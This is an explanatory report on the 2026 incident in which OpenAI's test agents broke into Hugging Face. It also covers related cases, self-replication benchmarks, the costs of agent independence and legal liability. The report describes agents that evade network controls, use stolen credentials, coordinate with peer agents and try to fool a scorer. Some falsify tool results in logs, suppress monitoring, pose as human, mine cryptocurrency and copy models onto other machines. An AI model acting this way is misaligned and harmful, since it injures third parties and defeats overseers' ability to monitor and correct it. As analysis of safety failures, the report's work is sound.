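The attack shrank at about 01:30 on 12 July, when many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR could not establish why, but thinks an outside process probably ended them, since they had not discussed running out of budget. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. One assumed the error messages were due to maintenance and waited. Another reported on the board that its stolen credential had stopped working.

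### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to separate real threats from false alarms, flagged a combination of suspicious signals. Staff closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and told the police. The company found no sign that anyone had altered the public models and datasets.

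Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. By then the company knew that agents had carried out the attack, but not whose they were. It suspected either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a downloadable model that had no safeguards.

Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the suppliers' safety filters rejected the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company then used GLM-5.2, one of the downloadable models in AISI's comparison, on its own computers. The OpenAI agents that attacked it had worked without such filters.

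OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its data. Two days later a security alert went off at OpenAI because agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and that its records of the attack contained the name of an OpenAI server.

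OpenAI stopped the tests that day and disclosed its role on 21 July. It shut down the research model and related models by 23 July, then found one more version still running and shut that down on 29 July.

OpenAI could have switched these agents off at any time, which fits the dependence argument, but it did not know about the attack until a week after it had ended. Hugging Face knew, but it could only shut the agents out of its own systems.

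### Reconciling the numbers

Reported figures for the incident seem to conflict, mostly because they count different things. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Both numbers are small compared with the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched. If there were 20,000, no more than 6% found the board, but most of those then attacked a real company. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) mentions only "dozens", which is far too low.

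Hugging Face's disclosure refers to more than 17,000 recorded events. Its later technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), raises this to about 17,600 actions that investigators could recover. METR's figure of more than 70,000 counts the messages and files on the board, so it measures how much the agents communicated, not how much they did to Hugging Face.

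The length of the attack depends on where one starts counting. According to the timeline, as quoted by skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside the company's systems. But the recorded actions cover almost four and a half days, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. Investigators recovered this record from a rented computer that the agents had also broken into, and METR dates that break-in to the morning of 9 July. The first two days therefore probably show preparation. The first successful attack on Hugging Face came at about 04:40 on 11 July, 57 and a half hours before the last recorded action, which fits the figure of two and a half days.

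Hugging Face says the agents reached five datasets, while OpenAI's figure of four refers to code repositories. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face first described the data as "internal" but later corrected that description and the length it gave for the campaign. OpenAI says the data included a large private file from a user's account, so at least some of it belonged to outsiders.

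OpenAI's and METR's accounts are harder to reconcile on the number of credentials. OpenAI says an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while METR says it found two that worked. The other 12 may have expired, but OpenAI also says the agent confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, without saying how many accounts this included.

### What OpenAI granted and what the agents took

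OpenAI gave its agents much less access than AISI did, and no open internet connection. The agents acquired most of the access they used in the attack themselves.

| What the agents used | Kind of access | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| A computing environment with a command line and programming tools | Granted | OpenAI |
| The server for installing software | Granted | OpenAI |
| The message board | In between | The agents made it on that server, with permissions they already had |
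| The internet | Acquired | The agents got around OpenAI's network controls |
| Hugging Face users' credentials | Acquired | Users had left them exposed in public |
| A storage account with another company | Acquired | Its owner's credential was also exposed |
| A rented computer at the cloud company Modal | Acquired | One of Modal's customers was renting it |
| Hugging Face's own credentials and servers | Acquired | Hugging Face, once the agents were inside |

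For the message board, the agents needed only permission to install software, which OpenAI had given them on purpose. A list of each agent's permissions would not have revealed that a thousand of them could use this one to talk to one another. Least privilege normally means checking one program at a time, but the danger here came from many programs sharing a server.

OpenAI could still have prevented the attack by giving the agents less access. It has since removed the server from this research environment. But OpenAI had a reason to take the risk, because agents that cannot install software can do less of the work it wants to measure.

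The agents also depended on human mistakes. Somebody put working credentials in a public dataset, a Modal customer ran a program that did not require a login, and Hugging Face's servers accepted genuine credentials. Each of these mistakes is common. A human intruder might have needed days to find them all, but hundreds of agents could search at once and share what they found.

### What the agents were after

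In all three accounts, the agents were trying to cheat on the test, but the accounts differ on how breaking into Hugging Face was supposed to help them. Hugging Face concluded that its intruder wanted to steal the solutions, and OpenAI likewise describes agents that went looking for solutions online.

METR found that the agents were more interested in the scorer, the program that decides whether an agent has passed, than in the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs, stored at Hugging Face, would show how this check worked and how to fool it.

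Hundreds of the agents broke into Hugging Face to learn how to fool a check that OpenAI had not set up. They could have submitted their flags and passed.

METR's explanation seems better because it accounts for why agents that had the answers kept going, and it draws on the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked. That reasoning also shows that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers". At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

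The investigation had serious limits, most of which METR itself acknowledges. The roughly 1,300 records it received were too long for three people to read, so it had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. METR noticed that the model often took the point of view of the agents in the records, which could have made those agents look better than they were. METR accepted no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report.

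OpenAI also set the scope of METR's inquiry. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted it to 7–13 July. The formal period began on 26 June, but nearly everything METR examined came from those seven days in July. The inquiry did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

Some of the records were unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had replaced the result of a tool call with a false one. OpenAI states that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but METR found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. The two may be describing different sets of records. METR saw only small, obvious trials and could not rule out better-hidden ones, so agents can sometimes alter even a detailed log.

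### A bad test, a careless company or a determined agent

OpenAI blames the incident partly on an unlucky combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. It has some evidence for this from follow-up experiments, in which the harness and instructions from its commercial products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. A second model that reviews risky tool calls would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These are OpenAI's own preliminary results, but it is plausible that an ordinary customer's agent would have behaved better.

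Similar behaviour had started in May, during training on tasks that had nothing to do with hacking, which makes it harder to explain the break-in as the result of a bad test. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents it could not open, and it tried to break into the software server to reach the internet. A few days later, two agents needed the same file from a protein database. One left a note asking other agents to upload it, and the other used an exposed credential to look for it on Hugging Face.

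Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and points to OpenAI's choice to run dangerous models in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's own chronology largely supports him, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also concludes that the company missed several signals.

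| Date | What OpenAI could see | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and unauthorised internet access | The tests continued |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using a message board | The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the software server and overloaded it | Staff took the server offline, replaced it and reported the flaw to its maker |
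| 7 July | The known flaw was fixed | The tests resumed |
| 8 July | New agents set up another message board | OpenAI did not notice |

OpenAI responded on 5 July, and staff fixed the server that the agents had just taken over to get around a restriction. But the agents still had as much reason to look for another hole, and they found one within about two days. The staff who fixed the server could not have known about this second flaw, because nobody had discovered it yet. The leaders who handled security incidents had not grasped that agents were talking to one another. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

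A third reading emphasizes the agents. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had moved fairly cautiously. On this view, the damage was a side effect of the agents pursuing a goal despite every obstacle.

OpenAI's review of the research model's training suggests that rewards encouraged that persistence. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Training then reinforced such behaviour, and this kind of probing became more frequent during a training run. That is close to what Butlin requires of an agent, because the model had learned to take early steps for the sake of a later reward. OpenAI now describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned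 tasks" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

These explanations are more compatible than their supporters suggest. The impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to cheat, training had taught them to look for ways around restrictions, and OpenAI kept running the tests after seeing them do so. The last explanation is the most useful for assigning responsibility. An agent's determination explains why it attacked, but it does not excuse OpenAI, which had watched similar agents break through its controls two weeks earlier.

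People also disagree about how worried to be. In a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last. That forecast seems too strong, since agents broke through their limits on several other occasions in 2026. But the coordination was new, and OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of agents carrying out an attack without authorisation.

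### Australian health statistics and Anthropic's tests

Two other incidents help distinguish between the explanations. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The site concerned was a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the task was ordinary research.

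If the allegation is right, an agent went beyond its limits outside a hacking test. A researcher who finds that some figures are not public normally stops or asks for them. The agents in OpenAI's spreadsheet and protein exercises had treated missing information as an obstacle to get around, and the Australian case looks similar. The case is more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face in one respect, because far more people ask agents to find statistics than to break into computers.

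The second incident involved another developer, Anthropic, which disclosed at the end of July that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, some of them dating back to April. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) attributes the breaches to Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems.

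A bad test explains the most in Anthropic's case, because its tests were misconfigured. An agent that is told to hack something and mistakenly given access to real targets does not have to be especially determined to hit one. OpenAI's agents had to get past controls first. The remedy is still partly the same in both cases, because a test of hacking skills needs an environment that can contain the agent even when the agent attacks it.

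| | Hugging Face | Australian statistics portal | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Hack a practice target | Ordinary research | Cybersecurity tests |
| What the agents entered | One company's servers, plus accounts and a computer belonging to others | Non-public data on government websites, allegedly | Three organisations' systems |
| Best explanation | Persistent agents and ignored warnings | Agents treating a limit as an obstacle | Faulty test set-up |

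### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026. On 16 November, Bonta filed California's suit in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unnamed defendants whom the state may identify later.

The first of California's two claims is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about how safely it develops and tests its models, and that it allowed agents to enter other people's systems. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state quotes the company's safety promises and contrasts them with what it calls models that cheat, conceal their misbehaviour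 and attack third parties.

The second claim is public nuisance, which in California means a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people, such as air pollution from a factory. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that unsafe testing could harm companies, public bodies and internet users more than it benefits society.

Public nuisance looks like the harder claim to prove. Hugging Face is only one company, and it found no tampering with what the public downloads, which leaves much of California's case resting on harm that might still happen. The state can reply that a court may stop a danger before it injures a whole town. The other claim has a firmer basis because the court can compare OpenAI's public assurances with the company's own chronology of missed warnings. California doesn't have to show for either claim that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack.

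The complaint also alleges that the attack was part of a pattern. Bonta called it "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The number comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

IBTimes UK points out that the 80 incidents are the company's own reports, not separately confirmed cyberattacks. They may include incidents much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, such as an agent leaving a test environment for a minute and touching nothing. Counting such incidents could explain some of the gap between the two numbers, but the public can't tell how much, and the Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI has not answered detailed questions from Bonta's office.

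California wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works, including by requiring monitoring systems and secure testing environments. It also wants OpenAI to return money or property acquired through unfair competition, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation.

The size of that penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, every defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted each of the 17,600 recorded actions against Hugging Face, the figure would be $44 million. A court order on testing would probably matter more than either amount.

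OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI developer has identified. He said the company had published detailed reports, including independent ones, and strengthened its safeguards since July. Anthropic's disclosures and AISI's tests support his point that the problem is common, but they don't address the more specific complaint that OpenAI resumed its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over one of its servers.

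The complaint also relies on what OpenAI has published since. According to the Associated Press, the company reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress security alerts and disable monitoring. Such disclosures help other developers but also give prosecutors and plaintiffs material to use, so a company's lawyers may advise it to publish less next time. METR had a similar worry and admitted that it affected some choices in drafting and editing its report.

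The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces that a group of 15 states wants answers about the incident. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the experimental research model, and the public never had access to it, although the announcement states that OpenAI "released" it in July.

No court had ruled on California's claims when IBTimes UK reported on the suit in November, and none of the reports on it mentions a criminal charge. Hugging Face had told the police about the break-in before anyone knew that the intruder was OpenAI. In August the security expert Bruce Schneier asked on his blog why there were no charges under computer-crime law. A charge would be difficult because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended its agents to enter Hugging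 Face.

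## Whether an agent can keep itself running

The dependence argument's third claim is that people run the computers and can switch them off. To escape that control permanently, an agent would have to find computers, pay for them or steal them, and keep a working model running on them while people tried to stop it. No known agent has done all of this, but one took over some of its developers' hardware for a purpose nobody had given it.

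### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba built ROME, a model for programming agents. The team trained it partly by reinforcement learning on tasks inside closed-off environments.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from training servers, and the team using the servers later traced the violations to the AI agent it was training. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to explore the company's internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, which earns new coins through large numbers of calculations. The team first suspected a network mistake or an outside intruder. When the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals, the team compared their timing with its records of the agent's work. It found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling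 tools and running code, and found from the logs that the agent had started the activity itself.

The agent mined cryptocurrency on GPUs, the specialised processors that AI models run on, which Alibaba had provided for training. It also opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, which could have given someone outside a way past the firewall. Its tasks required neither action. Alibaba had given the agent access to the processors but had not authorised it to mine on them, so the case falls between granted and acquired access. The team does not report that the agent gained any computers of its own.

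The matching times are good evidence that the agent started the mining, but the team published none of the logs and doesn't say how much the agent mined or in how many runs. It also doesn't say who controlled the outside address or the account that would have received the coins. If the agent couldn't spend the coins, mining them brought it no closer to independence.

The reason for the mining is also unclear. The team calls such behaviour "instrumental side effects" of training, which suggests that the agent mined because money or computing power would help it do something else. That is possible, but the agent may instead have reproduced a familiar pattern, since language models are trained on a lot of text about what people do with spare GPUs. Outsiders would need the logs to tell which explanation is right.

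### The four parts of self-sufficiency

AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of 20 tests from 2025, measures the abilities an agent would need to copy itself across the internet and stay there. AISI tested seven leading models on simulated versions of the tasks.

| What the agent needs | Example of a task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Money and computers | Open an account with a cloud company | Good at renting suitable machines and sending cryptocurrency, some success at persuading simulated people to give money, complete failure at an identity check |
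| A copy of the model | Get a model's weights past security measures | Poor against more realistic defences |
| A working copy elsewhere | Set up a copy that can then copy itself again | Poor |
| Staying in operation | Keep control of a network of machines | Poor |

The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 tests, and on nine of them in their hardest versions. The scoring was generous because it required only one success in ten attempts. An agent that succeeds 7% of the time has about a 52% chance (1 − 0.93¹⁰) of meeting that standard. A real theft of model weights might not allow ten attempts, because the first failure could set off an alarm.

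The tests could also have understated the models' abilities, because some models claimed to have finished tasks they had not started, and some noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue. AISI expected the identity check to become easier for models to pass as image generators improved.

In its later *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI tracks progress on 11 of the 20 tests. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models were still best at getting money and computers, and weakest at setting up copies and keeping them running.

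AISI thought these models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. As a rough illustration, an agent with a 60% chance at each of four independent stages would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). Trying again could improve its chances but would also give people another opportunity to notice. AISI adds in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not show that a model could copy itself in practice or would try to.

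### Copying a model from one machine to another

A newer paper, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), tested several of these steps together. Agents were told to break into a practice machine and set up a working copy of a model there.

| Model | Released | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
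| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

These rates exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, and Opus 4.6 refused in four of its 40. With refusals included, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 15% of its runs and Opus 4.6 in 73%.

The practice machines were easy targets. Each had one simple weakness and no further defences, and already had the expensive processors the copy needed. The agents also didn't have to find money, pass an identity check or hide from anyone.

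Claude and GPT copied Qwen, a downloadable model, because they could not copy their own weights, which stay on their developers' servers. Qwen models could copy themselves, and a fairly small one succeeded in 33% of its runs on a single processor. In a separate demonstration, that model spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers gave it one instruction at the start and did not intervene again until they ended the experiment.

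This result matters for the third claim because nobody can shut down every copy of a downloadable model. If such a model spread, the owner of each computer would have to find and remove the copy there. By contrast, OpenAI can stop every copy of GPT-5.4 by turning off its own servers, unless someone steals the weights.

The results don't show that an agent would start copying itself unprompted. In its trends report, AISI found no evidence of models trying to do so spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which models did try, one after researchers gave them access to a group of servers and put them under pressure, and the other after they were told they would be replaced. Those studies show that such situations can prompt an attempt, but not that agents make one during ordinary work.

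The biggest developers now give this ability less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic once treated it as a reason to require stricter safeguards but has since removed it from the relevant thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company releases a model. Those decisions look questionable now that the success rate has risen from 6% to 81% between models released nine months apart, even though the targets were easy.

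### Paying for the computers

An agent that rents eight processors at an assumed $2.50 an hour each would owe about $14,600 a month (8 × 730 hours × $2.50).

Current GPU rental prices vary widely. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median of $1.60 an hour in November 2026 for processors from 2020 to 2023, and $5.45 for the newest generation. The older group includes the H100, which many companies use to run large models, but also cheaper chips. For the H100 alone, Narahari, who writes for the GPU rental company Akash, cites a market median of about $3.39 an hour in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026). Amazon charges $47.757 an hour for a reserved block of eight H100s, according to *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (IntuitionLabs, 2025, updated October 2026).

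| Price basis | Per processor per hour | Eight processors for a month |
|---|---|---|
| Median, 2020–2023 generation | $1.60 | $9,300 |
| Original assumption | $2.50 | $14,600 |
| Market median, H100 | $3.39 | $19,800 |
| Median, newest generation | $5.45 | $31,800 |
| Amazon, block of eight H100s | $5.97 | $34,900 |

The median H100 price is probably the best single figure, and it raises the bill about a third above the original assumption. A less capable agent would cost less. For example, the larger Qwen model in Air and colleagues' experiment ran on two H100s, which would cost about $4,900 a month at that price.

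To cover $19,800 a month, an agent would need a profit of about $650 a day. No agent that has run a business has shown a profit close to that. Luna's shop was losing money. Project Vend largely stopped making weekly losses, but Anthropic has not reported profits on this scale. People also gave both agents money, premises and a legal identity to start with.

Mining is unlikely to cover the cost of renting a GPU either. If a GPU regularly earned more from mining than from rent, its owner would mine with it instead of renting it out. Mining could have made sense for the Alibaba agent only because Alibaba was paying for the hardware and electricity.

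An agent could avoid paying for computing power by stealing it, as criminals have done through other companies' cloud accounts. Some of them ran up $100,000 in charges in a day, enough to rent eight H100s for about five months. But the account owner eventually sees the bill, so larger thefts are easier to notice. An agent that stole a little from each of many victims might last longer, though it would have to hide more break-ins.

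A cheaper legal option is for the agent to keep only its harness on a small rented computer and buy the model's output from a supplier as needed. AISI's long hacking run with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 this way. The agent would depend on the supplier, which could close its account, but it could switch to another supplier if it already had an account there.

Lasting independence still looks difficult, mostly because no agent has shown that it can get money, keep access to computers and avoid detection at the same time. Self-copying has become much less of an obstacle since 2025.

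### How long it took people to notice

An agent can do damage in the time before someone notices and stops it. The developer or operator pays for the computers during that time, so the agent doesn't need to be able to support itself for months.

| Incident | First known action | Discovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, noticed by the victim | 9 July 2026, with the break-in on 11 July | About 11 July | About two days, but a day or less from the break-in |
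| Hugging Face, traced by OpenAI to its own agents | 9 July | 20 July | About 11 days |
| Australian Medicare statistics | June 2026, according to California | Unclear | Unknown |
| Anthropic's tests, earliest incident | April 2026 | 23 July | 12 to 16 weeks |
| AISI's tests | 25 July | 28 July | Up to three days |

The date Hugging Face noticed the attack is approximate. It comes from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The break-in began on a Saturday, which probably slowed the response.

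Anthropic took the longest to find its incidents, and found them only because it went looking. After OpenAI's disclosure, it reviewed 141,006 old test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Willison, 2026) reports that Claude had entered the systems of real organisations in six of those runs, four of them affecting the same organisation. That is about one run in 23,500, so spot checks would probably have missed them. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions either, according to The State of AI. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on 23 July, according to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*.

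One of Anthropic's agents stopped during an attack only because the model itself decided to. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes how three of the company's models reacted to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems and kept attacking. Mythos 5 worked out that it was on the live internet but then concluded, wrongly, that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, although Anthropic thought that even this model had gone too far.

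Relying on that kind of restraint would be risky. The research model was the newest of the three, which is encouraging, but one incident per model is weak evidence of how often each would stop.

### When switching off prevents harm

Being able to switch off an agent prevents a particular harm only if people notice the problem and act before the harm is done.

In AISI's tests, it took up to three days to notice an incident and about an hour to respond. Halving the response time would have saved about half an hour, while halving the time to notice would have saved up to a day and a half. The agent behind the most serious incident was active for 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*, so noticing a day and a half earlier might have prevented some of its deceptions. For most organisations, better monitoring would probably help more than a faster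 way to shut agents down.

How much a late switch-off achieves also depends on the harm:

- **Costs that build up.** Mining wastes electricity and processor time every hour, so stopping it after a day prevents most of what a month of mining would have cost.
- **Sudden damage.** An agent can delete a database in moments. Switching it off afterwards may protect other databases, but only a backup will restore the first one.
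- **Damage that outlasts the agent.** A stolen password works until someone changes it, and a malicious package can keep spreading after the agent that published it has stopped. Copied data may never be recoverable.

Stopping an agent may also take more than suspending its accounts. Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet* reports that GitHub suspended accounts that agents had created during AISI's tests, and that an agent then submitted an appeal in which it posed as a human. Only AISI could shut down the agent itself. Like GitHub, victims can usually block an agent's access but can't shut it down, as was the case for Hugging Face.

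A check before an action is more useful than an off switch against sudden or lasting damage. A permission rule that blocks deletions, or a network that lets an agent reach only approved websites, works even if nobody is watching. Such checks can fail, as OpenAI's network controls did, and they block some legitimate work. But they give people time they wouldn't have if they relied on an alert.

Finally, the people who can shut an agent down have to be willing to do it. In June, OpenAI's staff found a test run using a message board and could have ended it, but they let it continue. Stopping a run interrupts expensive work, and most alerts are probably harmless, so a developer often has a reason to wait for clearer evidence. But an agent that can take over a company's servers in half a day may do so before that evidence arrives.

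## Who is to blame when an agent is involved in a crime

Once someone has stopped an agent, its victim will want compensation, and a prosecutor may ask whether anyone committed a crime. The law is easier to follow in a smaller case than the one at Hugging Face.

Suppose a furniture retailer runs an agent that uses a developer's model. A pricing analyst at the retailer tells the agent to collect a competitor's public prices for office chairs. The competitor shows some prices only to trade customers who log in. The agent finds a password that one of the competitor's employees left in a public code repository, logs in to the competitor's server and copies the full price list, including next month's discounts. The competitor spends $20,000 investigating the intrusion and changing its passwords. Nobody at the retailer or the developer knew about the login before the investigation.

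### Intent under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Reading prices on a public page is probably lawful, because a federal appeals court found in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) that the Act probably doesn't cover pages that anyone can open. Logging in with someone else's password can be a crime under the Act. A first offence carries up to a year in prison, or up to five if the purpose was commercial advantage.

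The Act also covers damage to computers caused recklessly or even by accident, but only if the person broke in intentionally. Johnson (2026) writes in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that federal prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

| Party | Guilty act | Guilty mind | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
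| The analyst (user) | Possibly, through the agent | No, she asked for public prices | She reads about the login in a progress report and tells the agent to continue |
| The retailer (operator) | Possibly, through the agent | No, unless an employee had one | A manager approves the use of other people's passwords |
| The developer | Doubtful, since it didn't set the task | No | It designs the agent to break in |
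| The agent | It sent the password, but the law treats it as software | None that the law recognises | New legislation |

The guilty act is easier to establish than intent. Dickinson Wright explains that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a program as an instrument of the person who uses it. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the analyst or the retailer used the agent to enter the server. But an instrument can do something its user never wanted, and neither of them intended the login.

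Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts treat a defendant as knowing a fact if they believed it was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. If the analyst suspected that the agent was using stolen passwords and switched off its reports to avoid confirming it, a jury could treat her as knowing. Gervais and Nay suggest in *The Phantom Agent* that courts might draw a similar conclusion about a company that refuses to test how its system behaves under stress. That would go further than the doctrine does, because a company may skip a test to save money or through carelessness, without suspecting what it would find.

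American law generally holds a company responsible for crimes that employees commit within their jobs and for its benefit, so the retailer can be guilty through its staff. Some courts have also combined what different employees knew. If an engineer knew that the agent tried passwords it found, and a manager knew that it worked on competitors' sites, a court might decide that the retailer knew both things. The court would still have to find that the retailer intended the login.

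Lawyers disagree most about whether the developer is to blame. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could claim not to have known that its agents might do this. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, said he would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands. Bailey is probably right about the password case, because a developer can know that some agents will misuse passwords without intending this login, just as a carmaker knows that some drivers will speed without intending each offence. Kajunju's argument is stronger against a developer that repeats a test after watching agents break out of it, as OpenAI did.

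Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on Hugging Face would read like an indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". That fairly describes the conduct, but an employee has a human mind, which is the element of the crime that prosecutors lack when the actor is an AI agent.

### What experts and the FBI say

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. According to The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, he said a company would have to be "at least reckless", by which he meant that it was substantially certain the crime would occur and went ahead anyway. That is close to knowledge, a higher standard than recklessness. Under either standard, the retailer in the example is not criminally liable if it had no warning.

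Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah said courts have never had to deal with criminal intent in something that isn't human, and he doubts they are ready to. Even if a court found that the agent intended the login, Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, thinks it would be hard to attribute that intent to the company, as the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* reports.

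When Senator Josh Hawley questioned him at a congressional hearing, FBI director Kash Patel said the bureau should use its resources against people who created rogue models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act". He added that the government could not punish people who lawfully built something that a criminal then altered. On that approach, the FBI would probably not pursue the retailer or the developer. But his second remark was about altered models, and nobody altered the model in the password case.

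Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor of computer crime, told the Los Angeles Times that the Justice Department has laws it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. The hacking statute would be an awkward choice because it requires the break-in to be intentional, not just reckless.

### What the competitor could sue for

The competitor's $20,000 loss exceeds the $5,000 minimum for a civil claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the competitor would still have to prove intentional access. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, describes a case in which a large online marketplace sued the developer of an AI browser agent under the Act. The agent allegedly entered customers' accounts and disguised itself as a human shopper. The court ordered this to stop and rejected, for now, the argument that an agent automatically has its user's authorisation. The order is on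 hold during an appeal. The marketplace's case is also easier to make than the competitor's, because entering the accounts seems to have been part of the agent's purpose.

**Negligence** doesn't require intent. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, lists its usual elements: a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury the law recognises, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. The competitor could argue that the retailer should have limited the agent to approved websites or required a person's approval before it used a new password. The retailer would reply that nobody expects a price-collecting program to break in. Calo thinks that reply is weaker now that agents have begun to break into systems.

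Another difficulty, unrelated to AI, is that in many American states a plaintiff generally can't recover purely financial losses for negligence if nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. The agent copied the price list and left the server intact, so the retailer might not have to pay even if it was careless. The competitor would have a better case if the agent had crashed the server.

A **product liability** claim would target the developer. A common American test is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The competitor could propose an agent that asks before entering any password its user didn't supply. The developer might answer that its model is only a component, and that the retailer should have built this check into its harness.

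Courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, which kept it outside product liability. That is changing. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company proceed. But product liability normally covers only injury to people and property, so the competitor's purely financial loss is an obstacle here too.

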